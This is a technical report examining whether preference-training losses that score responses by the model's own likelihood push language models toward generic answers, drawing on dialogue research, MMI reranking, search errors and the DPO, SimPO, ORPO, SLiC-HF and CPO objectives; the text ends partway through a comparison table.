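# Does preference training on raw likelihood push language models toward generic answers?

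## What is a generic response, and why might likelihood reward it?

A language model assigns probabilities to text by estimating how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers of chat assistants first train such a model on a very large collection of writing, then adjust it so that its answers come closer to what people want. This adjustment is called preference training, and it usually uses comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one.

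Several methods of preference training score an answer by the probability that the model itself gives it. A sentence such as "There are many factors to consider" is fairly probable after almost any question, so a method that rewards probability might reward such sentences and push models toward bland, uninformative answers. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, suspected the same cause behind the "I don't know" replies of early neural chatbots. Part of the argument is indisputable algebra, but the rest is a prediction about what training does, which needs evidence.

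### Probabilities and preference pairs

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response y given a prompt x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each estimated from the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. For example, a response of twenty tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of less than one in a million. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, log p(y|x), called the log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a response that leads another by one nat is about 2.7 times as probable.

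Longer responses tend to have lower likelihoods whatever their content, because each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than one. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) describes how a model trained only on long texts can therefore give a short text a higher likelihood than a long one and still almost never produce it. To correct for length, some methods divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, which gives the length-normalised likelihood. Stock phrases are often short, so a bias toward short answers is easy to mistake for a bias toward generic ones.

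A preference pair consists of one prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To learn from such pairs, researchers need a model of how people choose, and most use the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rank sports teams from match results. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it this way:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

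Here r(x,y) is the reward, a number for how good y is as an answer to x. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. In training, the choices are already known, and the training procedure searches for the rewards that make those choices most probable.

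In the classic pipeline, a separate reward model computes the reward r. A reference-free objective instead uses the trained model's own log-likelihood as r, often normalised by length. Training then adjusts the model until chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. The concern about generic answers arises from using likelihood as the reward.

### The response prior

Bayes' rule splits the log-likelihood into three terms:

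log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

The term log p(x|y) measures how well one could guess the prompt from the response. It is high for a reply that could only have been an answer to this prompt. The last term, log p(x), is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. The middle term is the logarithm of the response prior p(y), the probability of the response averaged over all prompts. A generic response is one with a high prior, so this term raises its likelihood whatever the user asked.

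Subtracting the middle term leaves pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI = log p(y|x) − log p(y)

PMI measures how much more probable the prompt makes the response. According to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), Church and Hanks applied PMI to pairs of words in 1990 and found that high-scoring pairs were usually related in meaning, such as "drink" and "coffee". Li and colleagues applied PMI to whole replies.

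Suppose a user asks why a sourdough loaf came out dense. One reply is generic ("There are many factors to consider"), and the other is specific ("Your starter was probably too weak; feed it until it doubles within six hours"). To keep the arithmetic easy, the probabilities below are invented and far larger than those of real responses.

| Reply | Probability after this question | Response prior | PMI (nats) |
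|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.7 |
| Specific | 0.005 | 0.00001 | 6.2 |

Given the question, the generic reply is four times as probable as the specific one, so likelihood favors it. PMI favors the specific reply, because the question makes it 500 times as probable as it is in general, but makes the generic reply only twice as probable. The generic reply's higher prior gives it a lead of 6.9 nats, and its weaker fit to the question reduces that lead by 5.5 nats. The remaining 1.4 nats correspond to the four-to-one ratio. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a reader would choose the generic reply 80% of the time if the reward is log-likelihood, but the specific reply more than 99% of the time if the reward is PMI.

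A generic response fits many prompts, which gives it a high prior but a low log p(x|y), and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which effect is larger. When a question has one short correct answer, that answer has the higher likelihood. A generic reply has the advantage when many good answers split the probability between them. If a hundred different pieces of sourdough advice each had a probability of 0.005 and a stock phrase had a probability of 0.02, a model sampling at random would give specific advice 25 times as often as the stock phrase, but the stock phrase would still be the most probable single reply. The problem therefore arises when a procedure selects or reinforces individual high-probability responses.

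Measuring the prior also requires choices, because nobody can average over all prompts. Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, draw a random prompt and sample a response to it, which amounts to sampling from the prior. They observe that averaging over more prompts improves the approximation. Li and colleagues instead computed the probability of a reply with no message in front of it. The two estimates can differ, and the Bayes identity is exact only for the average over prompts. The estimate also depends on the pool of prompts. "Let it rise longer" is a generic reply if all the prompts are baking questions. PMI also doesn't measure quality, since a reply that merely repeated the question about dense sourdough would have a high PMI without being helpful.

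Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the closest published statement of the worry in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. They apply the decomposition to the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, and call the part that comes from the prior "popularity bias". They argue that when the chosen response is boilerplate such as "That's a great question", this part becomes large and the model tends to favour safe, uninformative replies. Their immediate concern is narrower than the general worry. They want a signal for setting the margin γ, the amount by which a loss requires the chosen response to outscore the rejected one, and they argue that the likelihood gap is a bad one. In their supporting data, from human choices between assistant replies, likelihood gaps cluster near zero and overlap heavily between preferred and non-preferred responses. This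 is good evidence that the signal is noisy, but it does not yet show a lean toward boilerplate.

### Four properties that "bland" can mean

Complaints about bland models often run together four properties, and evidence for one of them is regularly taken as evidence for another.

A response is generic if it fits many different prompts. "Switch it off and on again" fits a large share of technical questions, so its prior probability across them is high. It is generic without being vague, since it gives a definite instruction. It is still an improbable reply to a question about a cracked screen. Generic replies can also vary, because a model with twenty such stock replies could choose a different one each time a user asked again.

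A typical response is one that the base model, meaning the model before preference training, assigns a high probability for a particular prompt. "The dough needed a longer rise" is a typical response to the sourdough question. It wouldn't help someone asking about taxes, it names a specific cause, and repeated samples may well name other causes.

Low diversity for one prompt means that repeated samples are alike. The clearest cases are in mathematics. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) estimated that, after training, a set of 16 samples for a grade-school problem contained only about 1.3 answers that effectively differed in meaning. Such answers can still be definite and specific. A worked solution to a problem about train times is specific to that problem, and it may not be one the base model would often have produced.

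Vagueness and excessive caution are problems of content. "I would hesitate to blame the starter or the flour without seeing your loaf" gives the baker no useful information, but it mentions starter, flour and loaf, so its prior is tiny and its PMI is high. Base models may rarely write such a sentence, and there are countless ways to hedge about bread. A remedy that subtracts the prior would not penalize this reply.

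A drop in per-prompt diversity, the kind most often measured, does not by itself show that a model's answers have become more generic. Per-prompt diversity compares repeated samples for one prompt, while across-prompt diversity compares responses to different prompts. A model that gives every question its own fixed, detailed answer has no per-prompt diversity, but it is not generic because its answers differ greatly across prompts. A model that answers every question by picking at random from twenty stock phrases is generic, despite having high per-prompt diversity, because it draws on the same phrases for every prompt.

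### What the standard objective implies

To judge whether a training method adds a pull toward common answers, one needs a baseline, and the usual one is the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Rafailov and colleagues state it as a maximisation:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model in training is π, often called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to y after x. E[r(x,y)] is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy from before preference training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

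This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because, for any one prompt, the objective can be rearranged into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and researchers in control theory derived versions of it in the 2000s. Work on language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

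Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. If annotators rate the two sourdough replies equally, the generic one remains four times as likely after training, whatever the value of β. The specific reply needs a reward advantage of 1.39β to become equally likely. With β at 0.1, that is only 0.14, and an advantage of 0.5 would make the specific reply about 37 times as likely as the generic one. The standard objective thus preserves any preference the reference model already has for common answers, but doesn't add to it. Any further shift toward them has to come from the rewards, including the human labels they are based on, or from a method that departs from this objective.

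Losing diversity doesn't necessarily make a model's answers generic, since the one answer it keeps repeating may be excellent advice about sourdough. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the KL term the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-reward response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the term, they interpret the solution as a Bayesian update in which π_ref is the starting belief and exp(r/β) is the evidence. (They call π_ref the "prior", which is different from the response prior p(y).) A small β still allows most of the collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the example of β = 0.001, at which a reward lead of just 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. They also point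 out that lowering β doesn't help a good but rare answer whose reward only equals that of a common one.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training often stops short of it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, note that practitioners sometimes omit the explicit KL term. They still consider the formula a reasonable description because training starts from the base model and rarely runs to convergence, so the trained model stays close to it. This assumption about typical practice holds less well for long training runs.

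### The hypothesis in testable form

This report examines the claim that preference training moves probability toward responses with a high response prior when the score is the model's own log-likelihood, raw or length-normalised. The claim also requires this shift to be larger than the same preference pairs would produce under a score that subtracts the prior or a reference model's log-likelihood. This comparison is essential because annotators may themselves like safe answers, in which case every method that fits their choices would produce more of them, and the likelihood score would not be the cause. A fair test also has to hold length constant.

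The estimate of p(y) must also stay fixed, and it should come from the reference model's prior. If it comes from the trained model, any phrase that model has learned to repeat will count as generic, even one that was rare before training. This new habit would be a real defect, but it would not support the hypothesis, which predicts movement toward responses that were already common.

A stronger version of the claim is that generic answers are an attractor, a kind of output toward which training moves a model from many starting points. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, offer a way to test such a claim. They passed 20 human-written texts along chains of language models for 50 steps, with each model rewriting or continuing the previous one's output. They then fitted a straight line that predicted a property of the final text, such as its length or toxicity,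 from the same property of the first. If the line has slope s and intercept I, and s lies between −1 and 1, the property converges on I/(1 − s) over repeated passes. That value is the attractor's position, and 1 − s is its strength. As a check, they estimated positions from the first ten steps and found by visual inspection that these matched the texts after fifty.

Perez and colleagues kept their models frozen while the texts changed, so their results do not carry over to training, but their method does. One would take several models that differ in how generic their answers are, train each on the same pairs, and plot final against initial genericness, measured as the average log prior per token. Suppose that models starting at −3.0 and −2.0 ended at −1.9 and −1.5. The slope would be 0.4, the strength 0.6, and the position about −1.2, which is more generic than either model before or after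 training. If both models had instead moved up by 0.5, the slope would be 1. Training would then have made them more generic without any sign that they were converging, so "attractor" would be the wrong word. Perez and colleagues found a convergent line for every combination of model, task and property they tried, so the position matters as much as the slope, and finding that some attractor exists would mean little by itself.

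Different starting points are also a harder test than different random seeds. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) infers an attractor from five seeds that ended within the same narrow ranges after ten generations. One measure was between 0.80 and 0.84 in every run. This agreement rules out end points that depend on chance, but it cannot show that a model with a different starting point would have ended in the same place.

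## What did dialogue research learn from replies such as "I don't know"?

ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from 1966, already gave generic replies. It searched the user's message for a keyword and, if it found none, gave a stock reply or copied an earlier line of the conversation, according to *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020). ELIZA's programmer wrote its stock replies, but the neural chatbots that appeared around 2015 produced generic replies without anyone writing them.

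Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a sequence-to-sequence network to predict the next line of a conversation from the lines before it. One part of the network encodes those lines, and another writes the reply token by token. Training raises the log-likelihood of the replies that people gave. Vinyals and Le reported that the model conversed well "despite optimizing the wrong objective function". Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, found that the most probable replies of models trained on film dialogue were mostly generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry".

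Li and colleagues trained a model on 20 million pairs of film subtitles and reported how it scored possible replies. When asked "How old are you?", it ranked "I don't know" first, with an average log-likelihood of −0.79 per token, compared with −1.64 for "Twenty-five". Because the scores are averaged per token, a bias toward short replies does not explain this ranking. Only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know". Yet four stock phrases, two of which begin with those words, made up 32% of the model's replies in the subtitle experiment.

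These were small models trained only on tweets and subtitles, without preference training, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The scoring arithmetic and several of the ways the remedies failed still apply to current models.

### Two ways to subtract the prior

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply with the highest mutual information with the message, a criterion they took from speech recognition and called maximum mutual information, or MMI. Their first rule, MMI-antiLM, subtracts a share of the response prior:

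log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

The number λ sets the size of the share. At λ = 0 the score is the log-likelihood, and at λ = 1 it is PMI. In the sourdough example, the generic reply led by 1.4 nats in log-likelihood and by 6.9 nats in log prior, so any λ above about 0.2 ranks the specific reply first.

The second rule, MMI-bidi, follows from the first if one rewrites log p(y) with Bayes' rule and drops the term that depends only on the message:

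(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

This rule needs a second model, trained on the same pairs with message and reply swapped, to estimate how well a reply predicts its message. With exact probabilities, both rules would rank any set of replies in the same order. In practice, each term comes from a separate model with its own errors, and the two rules had different problems.

MMI-antiLM produced ungrammatical text. The prior p(y) comes from an ordinary language model, which gives a low probability to anything unusual, including bad grammar. Subtracting λ log p(y) therefore favors garbled replies along with specific ones. Li and colleagues expected a λ below 1 to prevent this, because log p(y|x) also falls when a sentence is garbled. If a garbled ending lowers both log-probabilities by 10 nats, for example, then at λ = 0.5 the reply's score falls by 5. But the two drops can differ. If the ending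 lowers log p(y|x) by only 4 nats and log p(y) by 10, the score rises by 1, and a search through hundreds of candidates is likely to find such cases. Li and colleagues observed that their system tended to select ungrammatical replies that p(y|x) had failed to penalize.

To limit ungrammatical output, the researchers applied the penalty only to the first few tokens. The first words largely determine the rest of a reply, so penalizing them increases diversity the most. Ungrammatical stretches tended to come later, where the network's output depends less on the message and more on the language model. A penalty that faded gradually worked no better than a sharp cut-off. The fix suits replies of at most 20 tokens, many of which can be recognized by an opening such as "I don't". An assistant's answer today may run to several paragraphs, start with something specific and turn to boilerplate near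 the end, where a penalty on the opening has no effect.

MMI-bidi is hard to use while generating a reply, because p(x|y) can only be computed once the reply is complete. Li and colleagues therefore generated a list of candidates with the ordinary model and reranked it. They built the list with beam search, which extends partial replies step by step and keeps only the most probable, in this case 200 at a time. The candidates were generally grammatical, since the ordinary model had written them. But reranking can only choose from this list, so it misses any good reply that the beam search dropped for having too low a likelihood.

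Both rules applied only when the system chose a reply. Li and colleagues trained the component models with standard maximum likelihood, so they could adjust λ without retraining. They also added a length bonus and tuned the weights on separate development data.

### What the rules changed

The first experiment used 23 million conversational snippets from Twitter for training and 2,114 for testing. The second used 60 to 70 million subtitle lines. Subtitles do not identify the speaker, so Li and colleagues tested on about 2,000 exchanges from film scripts instead. They measured BLEU, a score for how many word sequences a reply shares with human replies to the same message. They also introduced two measures of variety. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words in all the replies, and distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the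 same total.

| Test data | System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Likelihood, beam search | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Likelihood, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Twitter | Phrase-based translation system | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Film scripts | Likelihood, beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
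| Film scripts | MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Film scripts | MMI-bidi | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Both rules improved every measure on both datasets, but they swapped places. Reranking did best on Twitter, and the direct penalty did best on film scripts, where it raised distinct-2 almost fivefold. Li and colleagues attributed the weaker reranking result to candidate lists that were already dull. (They print the BLEU gain of MMI-bidi on film scripts as 28.2%, but the scores in the table give 12.5%.)

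Li and colleagues then asked human judges to compare replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. MMI-bidi had an average advantage of 0.11 over likelihood with beam search (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14, where zero means no preference). Li and colleagues had told these judges to prefer replies that were more specific to the conversation. The result therefore confirms that reranking made replies more specific, but it is weaker evidence that people would have preferred them without that instruction. Other judges rated only overall quality and gave MMI-bidi 3.84 out of 5, but Li and colleagues report no such rating for the baseline.

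A high distinct-n score does not guarantee good replies. The translation system in the table had the most varied vocabulary of the five Twitter systems, yet the judges preferred MMI-bidi to it by 0.29, a much wider margin than over the likelihood baseline. Random words would score even higher on distinct-n. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, pointed out that distinct-n also ignores how evenly the words are distributed. A text in which two words occur 50 times each has the same distinct-1, 0.02, as one in which the first word occurs once and the second 99 times. They suggested measuring entropy, which is 0.69 nats for the even text and 0.06 for the uneven one. The two measures ranked systems differently when they reimplemented MMI-bidi on conversations from Reddit. Its distinct-2 was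 lower than that of the likelihood baseline (0.127 against 0.153), but its entropy over four-word sequences was higher (7.14 against 6.81).

### Was likelihood to blame, or the data?

Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, reviewed the existing explanations for dull replies. Li and colleagues blamed the objective. If so, a better way of scoring replies should help even with the same model, and their reranking experiments confirmed this. Others thought the model lacked a source of variation, so they fed it a random variable along with the message. This made replies more diverse, but Jiang and de Rijke objected that the diversity came from the added randomness and that the underlying model was no better.

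Another explanation for generic replies was that the network retained too little information from the message. If so, strengthening the connection between message and reply should make replies more specific without changing the objective. The Bayes decomposition shows why this is plausible. If the message has no effect on the model's output, then p(y|x) = p(y), so every reply has a PMI of zero and likelihood ranks replies by their prior alone.

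Jiang and de Rijke proposed over-confidence as another cause of dull replies. In a model they trained, the probability of the top token kept growing through the reply, and the last few tokens were repetitive or irrelevant. They proposed adding a term to the training loss that rewards spreading probability more evenly over tokens. If over-confidence is the cause, this should reduce dull replies without using mutual information. They illustrated the pattern with a single input and did not test the remedy.

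Other researchers blamed the data. A message like "What are you going to do?" has many good replies with different meanings, whereas a sentence has only a few good translations. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?* (2017), Wei, Lu and colleagues tested this idea by making translation data resemble conversation. They took 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs and shuffled some of the German sentences, so that a source sentence no longer determined its translation. They kept the model design and training objective the same.

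Without shuffling, the translations were 98.9% as long as the human ones, while the same kind of model trained on film dialogue wrote replies only 81.3% as long as the human replies. The translations shrank to 96.6% of the human length with half the pairs shuffled, 92.6% with three quarters shuffled, and 74.0% with all of them shuffled. Their words also became steadily more common. So maximum-likelihood training doesn't produce dull output on all data, but weakening the link between input and output is enough to cause some dullness. The effect is modest until all the pairs are shuffled, when the input carries no information about the output and common output is the best a model can do. Wei and colleagues conclude only that the data could be one cause of dull replies.

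Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the effect mathematically by splitting the log-likelihood into two parts:

log p(y|x) = log p(S|x) + log p(y|S,x)

Here S is the set of words in the reply. The first term measures how well the model chooses the words, and the second how well it orders them. For the message "I would add Metropolis to the list", Wu and colleagues give examples of good replies that praise the film, praise its director or ask whether it is based on a book. These replies share few words apart from very common ones, so a model that must cover them all gives common words the highest probabilities. Wu and colleagues then argue that the ordering term reduces to ordinary grammar and barely depends on the message. The derivation relies on rough steps, such as treating the words as independent, and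 is best read as an account of how the objective and the data combine. To address the problem, they added a ranking term to the training loss that lowers the scores of irrelevant replies.

### Was the search at fault?

Most of these explanations treat the model's most probable reply, called the mode, as evidence about the model as a whole. Serban and colleagues already had reason to doubt this. When they drew random samples from the same models that had answered "I don't know", the samples contained many topic-specific words and often seemed to stay on the subject. They gave no counts, but the percentages from Li and colleagues suggest that fewer than one in a hundred random samples would contain "I don't know" if the samples followed the training data. Beam search, by contrast, always picks the highest-scoring reply, so it can choose the same phrase repeatedly even if that phrase scores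 only slightly higher than the alternatives.

The most probable outcome can be very unlike the typical ones. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000, and almost every sequence contains some tails. Similarly, text that is as probable as possible at every step is entirely predictable, so it carries almost no information.

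The most striking evidence came from machine translation, where *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduced a search guaranteed to find the model's most probable translation. Since each added token lowers the log-likelihood, the search can abandon any partial translation that already scores below the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was empty, which is the extreme case of a generic response. BLEU was 30.3 with beam search, which usually missed the most probable translation, and 2.1 with exact search.

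Dividing by length removed most of this problem. On the part of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search scored 27.2 without length normalisation and 36.4 with it, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. They took the remaining gap as a sign of a deeper fault in the model. Length seems to have caused most of the problem in translation, where good outputs resemble each other. It was not the main cause in conversation, since "I don't know" topped Li and colleagues' list even after normalisation.

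Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model for preferring empty translations, but Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the problem was searching for the mode, the single most probable translation. They found that random samples from translation models matched human translations fairly well in length and word use, while beam search output differed from human translations in both. A thousand samples per sentence covered on average between 16% and 58% of the probability, and the mode had so little that they called it essentially arbitrary. They recommended drawing many samples and choosing the translation that agrees best with the others.

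*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model's most probable output, its mode, can be bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of ten equally likely bad outputs, each good abstract has a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output has ε/10. The bad outputs are therefore more probable once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model's mode is a bad output, even though sampling would produce one only about once in a trillion draws. With just 20 good abstracts, ε would have to exceed one third. This explains why the problem is worst for open-ended questions, which have many good answers. "I don't know" is a legitimate reply, not an error in the data, but it has the same advantage over specific replies, whose probability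 is divided among many alternatives.

Yoshida and colleagues also found exact modes for larger models, using 1,000 instructions. The base model LLaMA-7B had an empty mode for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The instructions with empty modes tended to be open-ended, while those with non-empty modes under LLaMA were mostly factual questions with a single answer. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the non-empty modes of the instruction-tuned models were usually of high quality. A high-likelihood answer can therefore be a good one once a few degenerate outputs are excluded.

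High-probability text can also be incoherent or repetitive rather than generic. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) reports that searching for probable text gives output that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop, and proposes sampling from only the most probable tokens at each step. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had people rate 30-token continuations written by GPT-2, an early large language model. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58, or −1.9 per token, and then fell. Their most probable examples repeated the prompt. One continuation of a passage about the Atlanta Falcons soon began to quote the passage's first sentence. Subtracting the prior would not remove such a reply, because copying the prompt gives it a high PMI.

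Less thorough search does not reliably improve replies. In the Twitter experiment above, greedy search, which takes the most probable token at each step, gave more varied replies than beam search. But *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling* (2018) found that greedy search scored well below beam search on every measure in 201 conversations with human judges, all using one trained model. For *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained a descendant of GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges and found that beam search raised distinct-2 from 26% to 49%. They had first removed bland replies, about 1% of the training data, by discarding those made up almost entirely of very common three-word sequences. That filter may be why beam search no longer led to stock phrases.

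Li and colleagues considered sampling but rejected it, arguing that one should find a proper objective and optimize it exactly instead of adding noise to a poor one. Eikema and Aziz would keep the likelihood-trained model but stop searching for its most probable output. Both agree that the most probable reply is a poor choice when many replies are good. The reranking results also show that a better score can improve replies without changing the model's distribution, so the evidence from this period counts more against using likelihood to select replies than against using it to train on human replies. A training method that rewards a model's own high-probability answers could have the same effect as selecting by likelihood, even in a chatbot that samples its replies.

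### Moving mutual information into training

Zhang, Galley and colleagues objected mainly that MMI did not make the model that generated the candidates any less dull. They also objected that the score is no longer mutual information once λ is tuned by hand. An earlier paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), had already used mutual information in training, as a reward given at the end of each reply. Zhang, Galley and colleagues combined this idea with a separate mechanism for variety and called the result Adversarial Information Maximization (AIM).

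They wanted two mechanisms because they saw two problems. A chatbot that alternates between "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest" is diverse but uninformative. Their example of a chatbot that is informative but not diverse is one that always says "I like music" and never "I like jazz". This example is awkward, since you can't learn anything about the message from a reply that never changes.

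To make replies more diverse, AIM adds random noise to the encoded message before the model writes its reply. A second network, the discriminator, scores how well a reply matches the message and learns to score human replies above generated ones. The model learns to narrow the gap between the two scores, which discourages it from writing less varied replies than people do.

For informativeness, a third network q(x|y) tries to reconstruct the message from the reply, and the model receives log q(x|y) as a reward. This works because the mutual information between messages and replies, which is the average PMI, has a lower bound:

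mutual information ≥ H(x) + E[log q(x|y)]

H(x) is the entropy of the messages, which training cannot change, and E is the average over messages and the model's own replies. The bound becomes exact when q reconstructs messages as well as the replies allow. However, q is hard to train because it may produce the same bland message whatever the reply. A variant called DAIM therefore trains both the reply model and q with the same combination of losses.

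On two million Reddit exchanges, distinct-2 was 0.153 for the likelihood baseline, 0.205 for AIM and 0.220 for DAIM, all far below the 0.616 of human replies. Judges who compared replies to 600 messages found DAIM more informative than MMI-bidi by 51.6% to 48.4%, a statistically significant but tiny margin, and the two were level on relevance. AIM, which lacks DAIM's second direction, was indistinguishable from MMI-bidi. Human replies beat DAIM by 61.5% to 38.5%. Judges thus saw little gain from using mutual information in training rather than in reranking, and training took 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation as the baseline.

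The DialoGPT team tried both reranking and reinforcement learning with a stronger model. For reranking, they sampled 16 replies per message and kept the one from which a backward model could best predict the message. Compared with the same model without reranking, distinct-2 rose from 26% to 46%, while BLEU over sequences of up to four words fell from 4.6% to 3.9%. They then used the backward model's probability of the message given the reply, p(x|y), as the reward in reinforcement learning. The reward improved steadily, but the model ended up repeating the user's message. Repetition is close to the best possible solution for this reward, since nothing predicts a message better than a copy of it, though the team suspected that such powerful networks get trapped in poor solutions. Reranking had avoided the problem because the ordinary model rarely wrote a copy among its 16 samples. A current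 model trained on this kind of reward would need another term, such as a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that copying no longer gets the highest total reward.

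## Where does raw likelihood enter preference losses, and which way does it push?

Early dialogue systems picked the candidate reply with the highest likelihood. Preference losses instead use the model's likelihoods to predict which of two responses a person or judge model has already chosen as better, and training corrects that prediction. In the first training step, this correction tends to push against generic responses, although labels, extra loss terms and length can all change that.

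### Five losses and their scores

A preference loss is a number that shrinks as the model's scores agree more closely with the labels. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. Below, y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. Most of these losses use the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry formula applies this function to the difference between two rewards.

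Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, takes the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues then replace π* with the model in training, π. Z(x) cancels again, and the loss for one pair is:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

In DPO, the reference model is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which it learns to imitate example answers. A response's score is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since preference training began. DPO doesn't divide this score by the response's length.

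Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the reference model, used length-normalised likelihood as the score and added a fixed margin γ:

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in y. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that this is DPO with a constant in place of the reference model, plus the margin and the division by length.

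Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to merge preference training with supervised fine-tuning. They define P(y|x) as the exponential of the length-normalised likelihood, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and convert it to odds, P/(1 − P). The loss is:

L_ORPO = −log P(y⁺|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y⁺|x) − log odds(y⁻|x) )

ORPO needs no reference model. The first term of its loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second, weighted by λ, compares the chosen and rejected responses. In the ORPO paper's runs with larger models, λ was between 0.1 and 0.25. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) argues that neither the single training stage nor the lack of a β parameter is essential to the method.

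Two other losses use the plain log-likelihood, with no reference model and no correction for length. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a comparison term that penalizes each pair by the amount the chosen response's log-likelihood falls short of exceeding the rejected one's by a set margin, 1 nat in the paper. A second term trains the model to imitate either example answers or its own best-ranked samples, which keeps it near its starting point.

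Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. DPO has to store and run two models. CPO needs only one because it uses a uniform reference model, which gives every response the same probability and so cancels. CPO also adds an imitation term for the chosen translations. They prove that, up to a constant, the comparison part of their loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss with an ideal reference model, one that already matches the preferred data. The proof therefore doesn't show that CPO approximates DPO as people normally run it.

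| Loss | Score of a response | Reference model? | Length-normalised? | Added likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log-ratio to the reference model | Yes | No | None |
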